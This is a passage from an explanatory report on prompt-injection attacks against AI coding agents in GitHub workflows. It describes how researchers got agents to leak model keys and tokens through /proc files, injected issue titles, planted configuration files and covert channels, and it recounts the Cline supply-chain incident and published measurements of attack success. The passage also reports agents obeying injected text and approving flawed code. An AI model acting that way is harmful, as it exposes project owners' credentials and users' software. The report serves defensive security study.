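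| Publishing key | A release workflow uploads new versions of the software with it | Release software under the project's name |

Microsoft adds cloud credentials and keys for other companies' services to this list. A triage agent needs a model key and a platform token but not a publishing key. A stolen GITHUB_TOKEN stops working when the job ends, but a stolen model key or publishing key usually works until someone revokes it.

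Programs often receive credentials as environment variables, which are named values that a program gets when it starts. For example, a workflow can put the model key in `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, and the harness looks it up when it calls the model. When one program starts another, the new program gets a copy of these variables unless the first removes some. A shell command that the agent runs would therefore receive the model key too, although it doesn't need it.

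Linux also has a folder called `/proc`, which contains a subfolder for each process (running program). The operating system generates the contents of the files in these subfolders when a program opens them, instead of storing them on disk. One file in each subfolder lists the environment variables that the process started with. An agent's file-reading tool can open these files the same way it opens a README, and a process can normally read them for other processes that the same user started.

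Removing a credential from one process doesn't protect it if the agent can still read the files of another process that has it. In 2026, researchers found this weakness in agents from Anthropic, GitHub and Google.

### The Read tool in Anthropic's GitHub agent

In June 2026, Microsoft's threat researchers described the gap in Claude Code Action, the ready-made version of Claude Code for GitHub workflows. Anthropic had protected the shell, which can run almost any program. The harness removed credentials from the environment variables of shell commands, then ran the commands in Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox. The credential removal turned on automatically for workflows that people without write access can start, including those that run on strangers' issues.

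Claude Code's Read tool, which opens files, ran outside the sandbox, in the harness's main process. That process needs the model key to call the model, and the key was in its environment variables. When Read opened the file that lists those variables, the result included the key. The sandbox protected the runner's credentials from untrusted instructions, but it covered only one of the two tools that a stranger's text could direct.

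The researchers tested this on their own workflow with the cleaning turned on. They wrote an injection of the kind that could arrive in an issue or comment, and the agent used Read to fetch the key. The injection also got past the model's tendency not to print credentials and GitHub's scanner for leaked keys, both of which depend on recognizing a key.

To steal the key, an attacker also needs a way to get it out. Besides the workflow's log, Microsoft lists a comment posted through GitHub's MCP server and a request to a site the attacker controls, made with the agent's web tool or the shell. Which of these are available depends on how the project has set up its workflow.

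Microsoft doesn't say how often the injection worked or report any victims. The flaw seems to have been hard to find from the outside, since an AI model that probed the running agent for an hour found nothing useful. The researchers found the flaw after giving the model the action's source code and a scrambled copy of the underlying Anthropic software, then directing its analysis and testing its ideas.

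Microsoft reported the flaw to Anthropic on 29 April 2026. On 5 May, Anthropic released version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, in which Read cannot open certain files in `/proc`, whatever the operator's settings. This closes the route Microsoft found, but it relies on a list of forbidden files, an approach Hardy criticized in the case of the Tymshare compiler. Microsoft points out that if Read had run in the same sandbox as the shell, the key would not have been in its environment.

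### Comment and Control

Two months earlier, on 15 April, the security researcher Aonan Guan had published a broader set of attacks. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, describes how he and two Johns Hopkins University researchers, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, obtained credentials from three companies' agents. The name is a pun on "command and control", the term for the servers that intruders use to direct hacked machines. In these attacks, GitHub takes the place of such a server.

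| Agent | Where the attacker's text entered | What leaked | Where it appeared | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | The model key and GITHUB_TOKEN | A comment on the pull request, and the workflow's log | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The title of an issue, followed by comments | The model key | A comment on the issue | $1,337 |
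| GitHub's Copilot agent | A hidden comment in an issue | GITHUB_TOKEN, a personal access token and two values for Copilot's own service | A file in a pull request | $500 |

Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws, had the fewest protections. Its harness pasted the pull request's title into the prompt, set no limits on the agent's tools and passed it all the workflow's environment variables. The agent followed instructions in the title, listed the running processes with their environment variables, and reported the credentials as a security finding.

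Gemini CLI Action put the issue's title, body and comments into the prompt. Guan's team filed an issue with an injection in the title, then added more instructions in comments until the agent posted the key.

The Copilot agent had the most protection. Besides training the model and instructing it in the prompt, GitHub had added three safeguards to the software around it. The first removed credentials from the environment of shell commands, but the harness and the MCP server, which ran as separate processes, kept them in their own environments, where the shell could read them. The second scanned the agent's changes for known credential formats but missed these because the agent had encoded them. The third was a firewall, which allowed connections to github.com because the agent has to submit its work there.

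The Copilot attack also needed someone to assign the issue to the agent, and that person would have seen only a harmless request. GitHub's filter for hidden HTML comments either came after Guan's test or missed his comment.

Guan also notes that attacks through pull requests are limited because outsiders usually submit them from a fork, their own copy of the repository, and GitHub by default doesn't give secrets to workflows triggered this way. Some projects override this default. The protection doesn't apply to workflows that start when a stranger files an issue, because those run on the project's own copy of the workflow.

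The companies disagreed about how serious the findings were. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, but said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked the command used to list processes and added security advice to the documentation. Guan objects that other commands can retrieve the same information, and recommends allowing only the tools an agent needs.

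GitHub first closed the Copilot report, saying that the issue was known and posed no significant risk, and that it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan replied with an excerpt from Copilot's code showing that GitHub had written a filter to keep these credentials from the shell. GitHub then reopened the report and paid him, but called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, GitHub had published a roadmap in March that included more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

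Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE number to these flaws by the time Guan went public. Many workflows name an exact version of the agent and keep using it until someone edits the workflow file. Guan said he knew some users were still on vulnerable versions. Without an advisory, those users had little reason to look for an update.

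### Novee's findings

In late July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that builds AI agents for simulated attacks, disclosed related flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. He tested each vendor's agent on the vendor's own repository with its default configuration, so the vendors couldn't blame a customer's settings the way GitHub's defenders did in the GitLost case.

A researcher found three flaws in Claude Code Action, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. The harness had pre-approved a few git commands that the agent needs to save its work. Before running a command, it applied 23 checks for suspicious text. One approved command passed every check because its text looked harmless, but git treated part of that text as a program to run. By opening an issue, a stranger could use this to run code and collect the workflow's secrets.

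Anthropic then removed most shell access. According to notes on Meged's conference talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, the harness still approved more than 40 read-only commands automatically but confined only some of them to the project's folder. The agent could therefore read files elsewhere on the runner, including the environment of its own process. A reporting feature copied each tool's result to the workflow's public summary, which published the secrets.

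Anthropic closed that channel, but the agent could still read the files. Meged then used Claude Code's web tool, which could fetch pages from about 98 approved sites without asking for permission. One of these was Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone can create pages and see how often each has been requested. By choosing which pages to request, the agent could encode a secret in the public counts. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) records this flaw with a severity of 6.0, fixed in version 2.1.163.

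Google's triage agent had a gap like the one in Copilot. The harness removed credentials from the process that ran commands, but that process could read its parent's environment, which still held them. A list of permitted commands should have prevented this, but the harness didn't enforce it when a command ran. The agent ran on every new issue in Gemini CLI's own repository, which has more than 100,000 stars.

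At OpenAI, the problem was a folder that two runs of the agent shared. The first run read and classified the issue, and the second, which held a GitHub token, applied the label. A stranger's issue text could lead the first run to write an AGENTS.md file in that folder, and the second run would load it as operator-level instructions. A separate program ran between the two, but it checked only the classification and did not stop the file. Other projects that use Codex would have this flaw only if they also pass a folder between runs with different permissions.

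### Approvals that are safe separately

Meged argues that prompt injection only delivers these attacks, and the flaws are in how the harness combines decisions about trust. In an interview in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he gives the example of a harness that approves a command because it looks safe, then publishes the output by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," he says, but together they let data out.

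The step that publishes a command's output treats the command as harmless because it is labeled "read-only." The label is correct in that the command won't change anything on the runner, but publishing a file is a different risk from changing one. Similarly, in the OpenAI case, the program approved a label and the next run trusted everything in the folder. Meged wants each component to check whether an earlier approval covers what it is about to do with the result.

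Findings from other researchers, Microsoft and Guan, support this argument. Anthropic, GitHub and Google each removed credentials from the environment of the process where they expected trouble, but left them in another process that the agent could reach. The cleaning worked as intended, but its designers wrongly assumed that it had put the credentials out of the agent's reach.

The model plays a larger part than the phrase "just the delivery mechanism" suggests, because every one of these attacks needed a model that followed a stranger's instructions. A more resistant model would make them rarer, but the published accounts don't give success rates, so they can't show by how much. The next section covers experiments that measure this, including Isbarov and colleagues' tests of credential theft.

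### Patching one finding at a time

Meged says each Anthropic patch showed him what the company now considered safe and unsafe, and therefore where to look next. He doesn't call the patches careless and thinks Anthropic was right to pay for each report, but he objects to treating each report as a separate bug. Paying a bounty for each bypass suggests that the problem is solved once the fix ships, even if the underlying weakness remains.

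Anthropic's response to the file reads is the best evidence for Meged's view. According to the notes on his talk, the company first said that reading files outside the project's folder was beyond its threat model (the set of attacks a product is meant to resist) and that it had never meant the restriction as a security barrier. It was interested in whether an attacker could get data out. Its next fix closed the output channel but still allowed the file reads, so Meged needed only another channel.

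The patches made attacks harder. Meged's first attack gave full control of the runner, while the last recovered a secret one character at a time through a public counter that other visitors can also change. That method needs many successful requests, and a single refusal could spoil the result. This is an improvement for most projects, though a patient attacker could still have taken a key.

Google changed more at once. Its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), is dated 24 April, nine days after Guan's post. It credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, and gives the flaws the maximum severity of 10.0. It describes two weaknesses in automated runs:

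- Gemini CLI has a mode that approves tool calls without asking, and in that mode it ignored detailed limits on shell commands. An operator who allowed only `echo`, which prints text, had in effect allowed every command.
- Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. If the folder contained a stranger's proposed changes, those settings could run code on the runner.

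Version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI enforces the limits on commands and loads a folder's settings only after the operator declares the folder trusted. Google warns that workflows relying on the old behaviour may lose their settings or fail without an error message.

Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, says that Google redesigned the agent's "entire trust model". The advisory describes a narrower change. It doesn't mention moving credentials out of the parent process, so the credentials' safety still depends partly on the operator choosing a short list of harmless commands. Meged still prefers Google's approach because Google presented the change as one to its trust model.

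OpenAI split its workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the files it protects. Because the jobs no longer share a folder, the second run doesn't depend on a check of everything the first run wrote.

Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws Meged presented. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) warns that organizations with similar default configurations may still be at risk.

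### The unauthorised Cline release

The attacks above were tests by researchers, but in February 2026 someone used a publishing key stolen from Cline, an AI coding agent that developers use in their editors or from the command line. The project's issue-reading agent had exposed the key. Cline's command-line version is distributed through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software.

Cline added an AI triage workflow on 21 December 2025. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow by filing an issue, and its agent, Claude Code Action, could run shell commands. Instructions in an issue's title could therefore make the agent run a stranger's code on the machine running the workflow.

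The triage workflow, which strangers could trigger, could read the repository and write to issues, but it had no permission to change code and no publishing keys. A separate workflow held those keys and released a new version each night. Both workflows used the same cache, where GitHub keeps files between runs so that jobs don't have to download them again. Code running in the triage workflow could therefore replace cached files that the nightly workflow would later load and run with access to the publishing keys.

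Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw and reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act on the report until he published it on 9 February. In *Clinejection* (2026), Khan writes that the nightly keys gave the same access as the keys for ordinary releases, because of how npm and the two registries for Cline's editor extension manage credentials. An attacker could have sent malicious software to millions of developers.

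Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes of the disclosure and began replacing its keys. It replaced those for the editor extension, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The npm page that staff used to check their work showed no active tokens, because the exposed token didn't appear there.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It added only an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version and revoked the token about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity estimated that version 2.3.0 was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in that period, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

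The attack probably began with issue text, but Cline's account doesn't prove it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used an issue title to reach the keys, and says that a third party later used the exposed token. He doesn't identify an issue that carried the injection or say who took the token or when. He credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, which fits the cache route. If the thief used that route, the injection must have run before Cline removed the triage workflow on 9 February.

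Users received software they hadn't asked for, a small harm compared with the malicious code the same token could have delivered. Cline found that the program itself was identical to the previous version, and it reports no stolen user data. It also checked every release from 21 December to 17 February, including the editor extensions, and found no other unauthorised version. These are the company's own findings, but anyone can compare the two published packages.

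Cline responded by removing its AI triage workflows and banning caches from workflows that handle publishing credentials. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. It also replaced its long-lived npm token with OpenID Connect, which has the workflow prove its identity to npm for each release, so there is no permanent npm token to steal.

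## How often do agents obey injected instructions in tests?

The researchers who took credentials from coding agents showed that such attacks can work, but most didn't say how many attempts they needed. A maintainer can't tell from one success whether an agent obeys injected instructions half the time or once in a thousand issues. Other researchers have measured the rate on live workflows and in a public contest, and model developers now publish their own figures.

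### Attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to run attacks under real conditions. For each run, it creates a public repository, installs a workflow with its secrets, and opens an issue or pull request containing the attack. GitHub then starts the workflow as it would for any project. When the job ends, GitInject checks the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every model call.

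The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Four of the workflows matched the vendor's published example. In the Gemini workflow, the researchers changed the trigger, because the default one doesn't give outsiders' pull requests access to a project's secrets. Google documents the option they chose but attaches a security warning, so the finding that attacks could steal Gemini's key applies only to projects that made the same choice.

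GitInject uses GitHub's API to check for attacks that leave evidence, such as a token in a public comment. Attacks that try to make a reviewer overlook a flaw leave no such evidence, so Gemini 3.1 Pro judged those reviews and the researchers checked every verdict by hand.

Each combination of attack, workflow and model ran five times, and on GitHub all five runs always had the same result. Of the 23 pairings of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Four of those 15 only increased the project's model charges. One oversized pull request cost the project $1.11, and $0.32 even when the model refused.

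For the other attacks, the result depended heavily on where the agent found the instruction. This table counts the successful attacks on each model, excluding the billing attacks and the tests of Cline.

| Model | Instruction in an issue or pull request | Instruction in a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
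| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the body of an issue or pull request. GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, obeyed both attacks it faced. The two Gemini Flash models resisted theft attempts but accepted a fake audit notice telling them to approve a flawed change. Seven of the nine models obeyed the injected instructions in both configuration files.

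### Configuration files that arrive with the attack

A review agent needs the project's files, so the workflow first copies the repository, including the contributor's proposed changes, onto the runner. Before the review starts, the harness loads its configuration file (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, depending on the vendor) from that copy, so a file the contributor added counts as operator-level text. Anthropic's ready-made agent includes an instruction to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

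In one attack, the file contained instructions to find a credential that the workflow had left on the runner and include it in the review. In another, the pull request added a security module that compared secret tokens in an unsafe way, along with a file stating that a separate security team reviews such comparisons. Claude's review did not mention the flaw, but Claude reported it when the researchers removed the file.

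They also sent identical instructions through configuration files and pull-request text. Among the seven models that obeyed configuration files, the instructions worked from the file in all 14 comparisons but from the pull request in only four. For example, on all three Gemini models, a request for Gemini's model key succeeded in every run from GEMINI.md and failed in every run from the pull request's description. Since the wording was the same, the difference came from which text the harness treated as trusted.

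To check whether these uniform results depended on one phrasing, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of each of two payloads for each route, then ran each paraphrase once against Sonnet 4.5. All 20 injections in configuration files succeeded, and all 20 in pull-request descriptions failed.

Whether an agent obeys still depends on the model. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused the instructions in both files, while older models from the same companies complied. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, obeyed both. The researchers think two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and add that a later change by any vendor could reverse an individual result.

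The platform can matter too. When the researchers moved two Claude Code attacks to GitLab and Hugging Face, the attacks through configuration files worked in all five runs on both platforms. On Hugging Face, the attempted theft also worked in all five runs from the pull request's description, although the same text failed on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives the description as much authority as the configuration file, but they did not confirm this.

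A stranger who can only file issues usually can't plant one of these files, because they arrive with pull requests. In the Codex flaw that Meged found, however, an issue was enough to plant an AGENTS.md file.

### The two attacks through issues

Two of the eleven attacks used issues. The first was a request for the agent to post its workflow's token, presented as a routine credential check. It failed in all 35 runs, which covered Anthropic's and Google's agents with three models each and Cline with GPT-4o mini.

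In the second test, the issue was disguised as a diagnostic request and asked for a list of the owner's private repositories. Anthropic's and Google's agents didn't supply the list in any of 30 runs. Cline, again with GPT-4o mini, posted it in all five runs.

Anyone could start Cline's workflow by mentioning the agent in a comment on an issue, and the workflow let the agent run any command. The agent presumably had a broader credential than the workflow's own token, since it could see private repositories. The list contained only names, but those are what a stranger would need to repeat the GitLost attack.

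GPT-4o mini refused to post a token but agreed to post the list in the same workflow. A request for a credential probably looks more like theft than a request for an inventory does. Google's agent may have been safe because it could run only five simple commands for reading and printing text, which didn't include the GitHub command-line tool named in the issue.

The zero success rates are only weak evidence that agents resist these attacks. If an attack fails five times out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still extends to 43.4%, according to the paper. By the same formula, it would take about 380 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 1%.

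### What simulated tests miss

Running real workflows is slow, so most earlier tests of agents use simulated tools, where a test program intercepts each call and returns a prepared answer. Isbarov and colleagues compared three such tests with GitInject on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In live runs, 14 of the 69 attacks succeeded.

| Simulator | Real successes it predicted (of 14) | False alarms (of 55) | Agreement with live runs |
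|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

AgentDojo missed ten of the 14 attacks that succeeded live (71.4%). The other two agreed with the live results more often, but only because they predicted failure every time and most attacks failed.

The missed attacks depended on details of the runner. GitHub's standard step for copying a repository onto the runner also saves the workflow's token in a file there, in encoded form. A real agent that follows an instruction to look for the token finds it. In a simulation, the model may look for it too, but the simulated shell has no such file, so the test records a failed attack.

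Simulators also overestimate the risk of theft. On a real runner, Anthropic's sandbox removes the token from the environment variables visible to commands, and network rules block requests to outside servers. AgentDojo enforces neither limit, so it predicted some thefts that could not happen.

Even a live test can mislead if it starts from the wrong account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested attacking an agent that repairs broken builds by hiding instructions in the error message of a failing test. The attack worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started because it checks for information that GitHub leaves out for outsiders' copies of a repository, so the researchers dropped the attack.

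The 71.4% figure rests on only 14 successes, with a 95% interval of 45% to 88%. The researchers also built six of the suite's ten tasks around things that exist only on a live runner, so a simulator was bound to do badly. They say none of the three was designed for this setting. Nakibly and Babo's replay of real attacks has a similar limit, since it also simulated the agent's tools.

### A contest with 272,000 attempts

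GitInject replayed a small number of fixed attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which participants could keep changing their attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security, ran it for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers helped. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

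The contest had 41 scenarios, of which 18 had agents that use tools such as email, 15 had coding agents and 8 had agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each, a user had given the agent an ordinary task, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as a comment in a file. The participant could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to try to cause. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took that action and its final message gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the message.

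| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at 2.51% across all models, compared with 4.82% against agents using other tools. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how often attacks succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have almost the same score on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

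Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because real attackers see less of the conversation than participants did. The organizers had also switched off the filters some vendors add around their models, which gave participants another advantage.

Other features of the contest lower the measured rates. An attack didn't count if the agent's message gave it away, but a thief who wants a private file from an issue agent doesn't need the attack hidden, since nobody reads the agent's reply before it is public. Judging by the paper's breakdown, Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, and most of those didn't count because its message revealed the attack. The rates also average over beginners and experts, and the 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts.

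Gray Swan then re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can successfully attack the strongest model therefore has a good chance against projects that use a different one. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios with only small changes.

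### What developers report

Several system cards, the documents in which developers publish safety results for new models, now include a test based on Gray Swan's attacks. The test measures the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 compares the company's models with competitors'. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes most of these figures, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the figure for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September.

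| Model | Success within 15 attempts, Anthropic's card | Success within 15 attempts, OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in one card and 27.0% in the other, so the two companies' tests evidently differ. The gap between Opus 5 and Astra is therefore only a rough guide, and comparisons within a column are safer. OpenAI cut its rate by about two-thirds from one flagship to the next. Luna has the worst score in the table and was the only model that obeyed any of the real attacks in the census replay.

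Success rates can differ more between tests than between models. In the contest, 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded. When Gray Swan re-ran the attacks that had beaten at least one model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. In a third test, which used only "very strong" attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

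The success rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

In a VentureBeat comparison of models up to Opus 4.8, only Anthropic had published how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.

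### What a low rate means

As calculated earlier, a model that follows 1% of malicious issues has a 63% chance of at least one leak in 100 independent attempts. With 15 attempts, the chance is 14%. If the model follows only 0.1%, it takes 1,000 attempts to reach 63%.

The published tests make it possible to check this kind of calculation against measurements.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
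|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

The measured rates are lower, and the gap grows with the number of attempts, probably because a one-attempt figure averages easy and hard scenarios. Attackers succeed quickly in the easy scenarios, and further attempts go into scenarios where they rarely succeed. The 63% for a 1% rate is therefore probably too high for a typical project whose attacker repeats similar attempts. It could be too low for a project with a weak set-up, or for an attacker who learns from each failure.

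An attacker can also file one issue in each of 1,000 projects and, at an average success rate of 1%, expect about ten successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) makes a similar point about Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate, because a deployed agent may read thousands of outside texts a day.

### Are better models solving the problem?

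The case for optimism is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. Anthropic's rate of successful attacks within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5, about two months later. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who finds this more exciting than any of the model's other scores. The trend also appears in GitInject, where the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused even the instructions in configuration files, and in the 720 failed attempts by Trajectory Labs.

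There is also reason to expect more progress. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that keeps producing new injections. It reports that Astra resists 99.79% of indirect injections in its internal tests, up from 96.23%, an 18-fold drop in failures. Schneier, a security expert, says nobody can prevent prompt injection in general but agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

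On a pessimistic reading, most of these tests measure resistance to attacks that developers already know about. Gray Swan's benchmark in the Astra card consists of 1,810 attacks from contests held in the first half of 2026. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks made against its own models to use in training, though it holds some data back. OpenAI's 99.79% comes from evaluations built with GPT-Red, the automated approach it also uses in training. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 research in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past systems that had reported an attack success rate of zero.

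The contest is the best evidence for this view. Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with attempts and never levelled off, so participants weren't running out of ideas. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, the strongest model, in 13 of 37 scenarios. The contest predates Opus 5 and Astra, so it can't show whether the same effort would succeed against them.

GitLost shows that a model can resist every attack in one test and still fail in another setting. Its workflow ran on Opus 4.6, which had resisted all 200 attempts in the coding test, but Levi got it to publish a private README. The two situations differed, and a request that fits an agent's job is harder to recognize as an attack than a demand for a password.

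How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Issues are public, so a maintainer might notice repeated strange requests and block the account. But an attacker can often rehearse in private, because a public project's workflow file shows the prompt and names the agent. The maintainer may then see only one odd issue from someone who has already made hundreds of attempts. GitInject has a mode that rebuilds the prompt from the workflow file and tests an attack directly on the model in under five seconds, compared with a minute or two for a live run. The researchers used it to prepare one of their attacks and then needed a live run only to confirm the result. In Gray Swan's re-runs, attacks that had succeeded once against a Claude or GPT model succeeded again on the same model at least half the time.

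## Which limits on permissions and posting stop the leak?

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, so operators need limits that still work when that happens. Software can enforce these limits when a stranger's text reaches the agent, when the agent reads private data, and when it publishes. Most available controls only partly block one of these steps, and those that block a step completely usually remove something the project wanted.

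### Restricting who can start the agent

GitHub records whether each author is the repository's owner, a member of the organization that owns it, an invited collaborator, someone who has contributed code, or none of these. A workflow can check this record before it starts the agent, which security engineers call an author filter.

Isbarov and colleagues propose letting only owners and members start the agent in the Cline workflow that posted a list of private repositories. Strangers could still file issues, but they couldn't get the agent to act on them.

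That is a major drawback for a triage agent. Anthropic's published triage example instead lets every account without write access start the agent.

An author filter on the trigger checks only the account that starts the run. If a maintainer mentions the agent under a stranger's issue, the check passes and the agent reads the stranger's text. In Agentic Workflows, GitHub addresses this with integrity filtering, which checks the author of each item the agent fetches. A program between the agent and GitHub removes every item below the integrity level the operator has chosen.

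| Level | What the agent can see |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and changes already in the project's main branch |
| Approved | Also items by owners, members, collaborators and certain bots |
| Unapproved | Also items by past and first-time contributors |
| None | Also items by people with no earlier connection to the project |

Public repositories use the "approved" level by default. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automating repository maintenance, recommends "unapproved" for triage, so that nobody's report goes unnoticed. But by GitHub's definitions, that level hides items from people with no earlier connection to the project, who probably file many of its bug reports. To include those items, an operator has to choose "none", and GitHub advises against applying the output of an agent at that level without review.

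The filter has two other gaps. It applies to what the agent fetches through its tools, so text that a workflow pastes into the prompt may bypass it. In a private repository, GitHub counts every item as approved, including a ticket that another program copied from a customer's email.

### Keeping private data out of reach

Four controls reduce the private data that the agent can read.

| Control | What it removes | What it costs | What survives |
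|---|---|---|---|
| A token limited to one repository | Access to the owner's other repositories | The agent can't consult related private projects | Everything in that one repository |
| No stored checkout credentials | The copy of the workflow's token that GitHub's checkout step leaves on the runner | Nothing, in GitInject's tests | The model key and any other credentials |
| File reading confined to one folder | The rest of the runner, including the `/proc` files that list credentials | Programs and files elsewhere that the job might need | Private files inside the folder |
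| No secrets in the agent's process | The chance to copy a key | Extra components to build and maintain | Use of the key's authority while the agent runs |

A token limited to one repository would have prevented both published leaks of private repositories. GitHub's integrity filter can also restrict which repositories an agent may read, but by default it allows every repository the token covers. According to *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, this setting can narrow the token's access but never widen it. An operator should therefore limit the token first and use the setting as a second check. The setting has an option to allow only public repositories, which suits an agent that answers strangers.

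Limiting file access to one folder works only if the limit covers every tool. Anthropic's file-reading tool exposed a key because it ran outside the sandbox that confined the shell. A folder limit also doesn't protect private files inside the permitted folder, which was the problem in the support-agent example.

GitHub confines the whole agent, rather than each tool, in a container, an isolated environment on the runner. The container has a read-only view of the machine's files, with empty folders covering selected ones, so the agent can run the installed compilers and scripts without seeing everything else. Installing separate copies of those programs in the container would isolate the agent better, but GitHub says this would duplicate existing set-up work and require access to more websites. GitHub's *Security Architecture* says the agent can also read and write the machine's home folder,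 so it may be able to reach a credential that an earlier step saved there.

The credentials stay outside the container. The agent sends its requests to the model through a proxy program that adds the model key and forwards them. A second program holds the GitHub token and fetches issues and files for the agent. Reading the agent's environment variables would then reveal neither credential.

This prevents theft of the two credentials, but the agent can still use them. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't check who is calling, so any code in the agent's container can send requests through it. The program holding the GitHub token will fetch any file the token and the filter allow. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and alerts for unusual use, such as traffic from a new address. These measures limit the harm from a stolen key and help the owner notice the theft.

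### Letting a separate job publish

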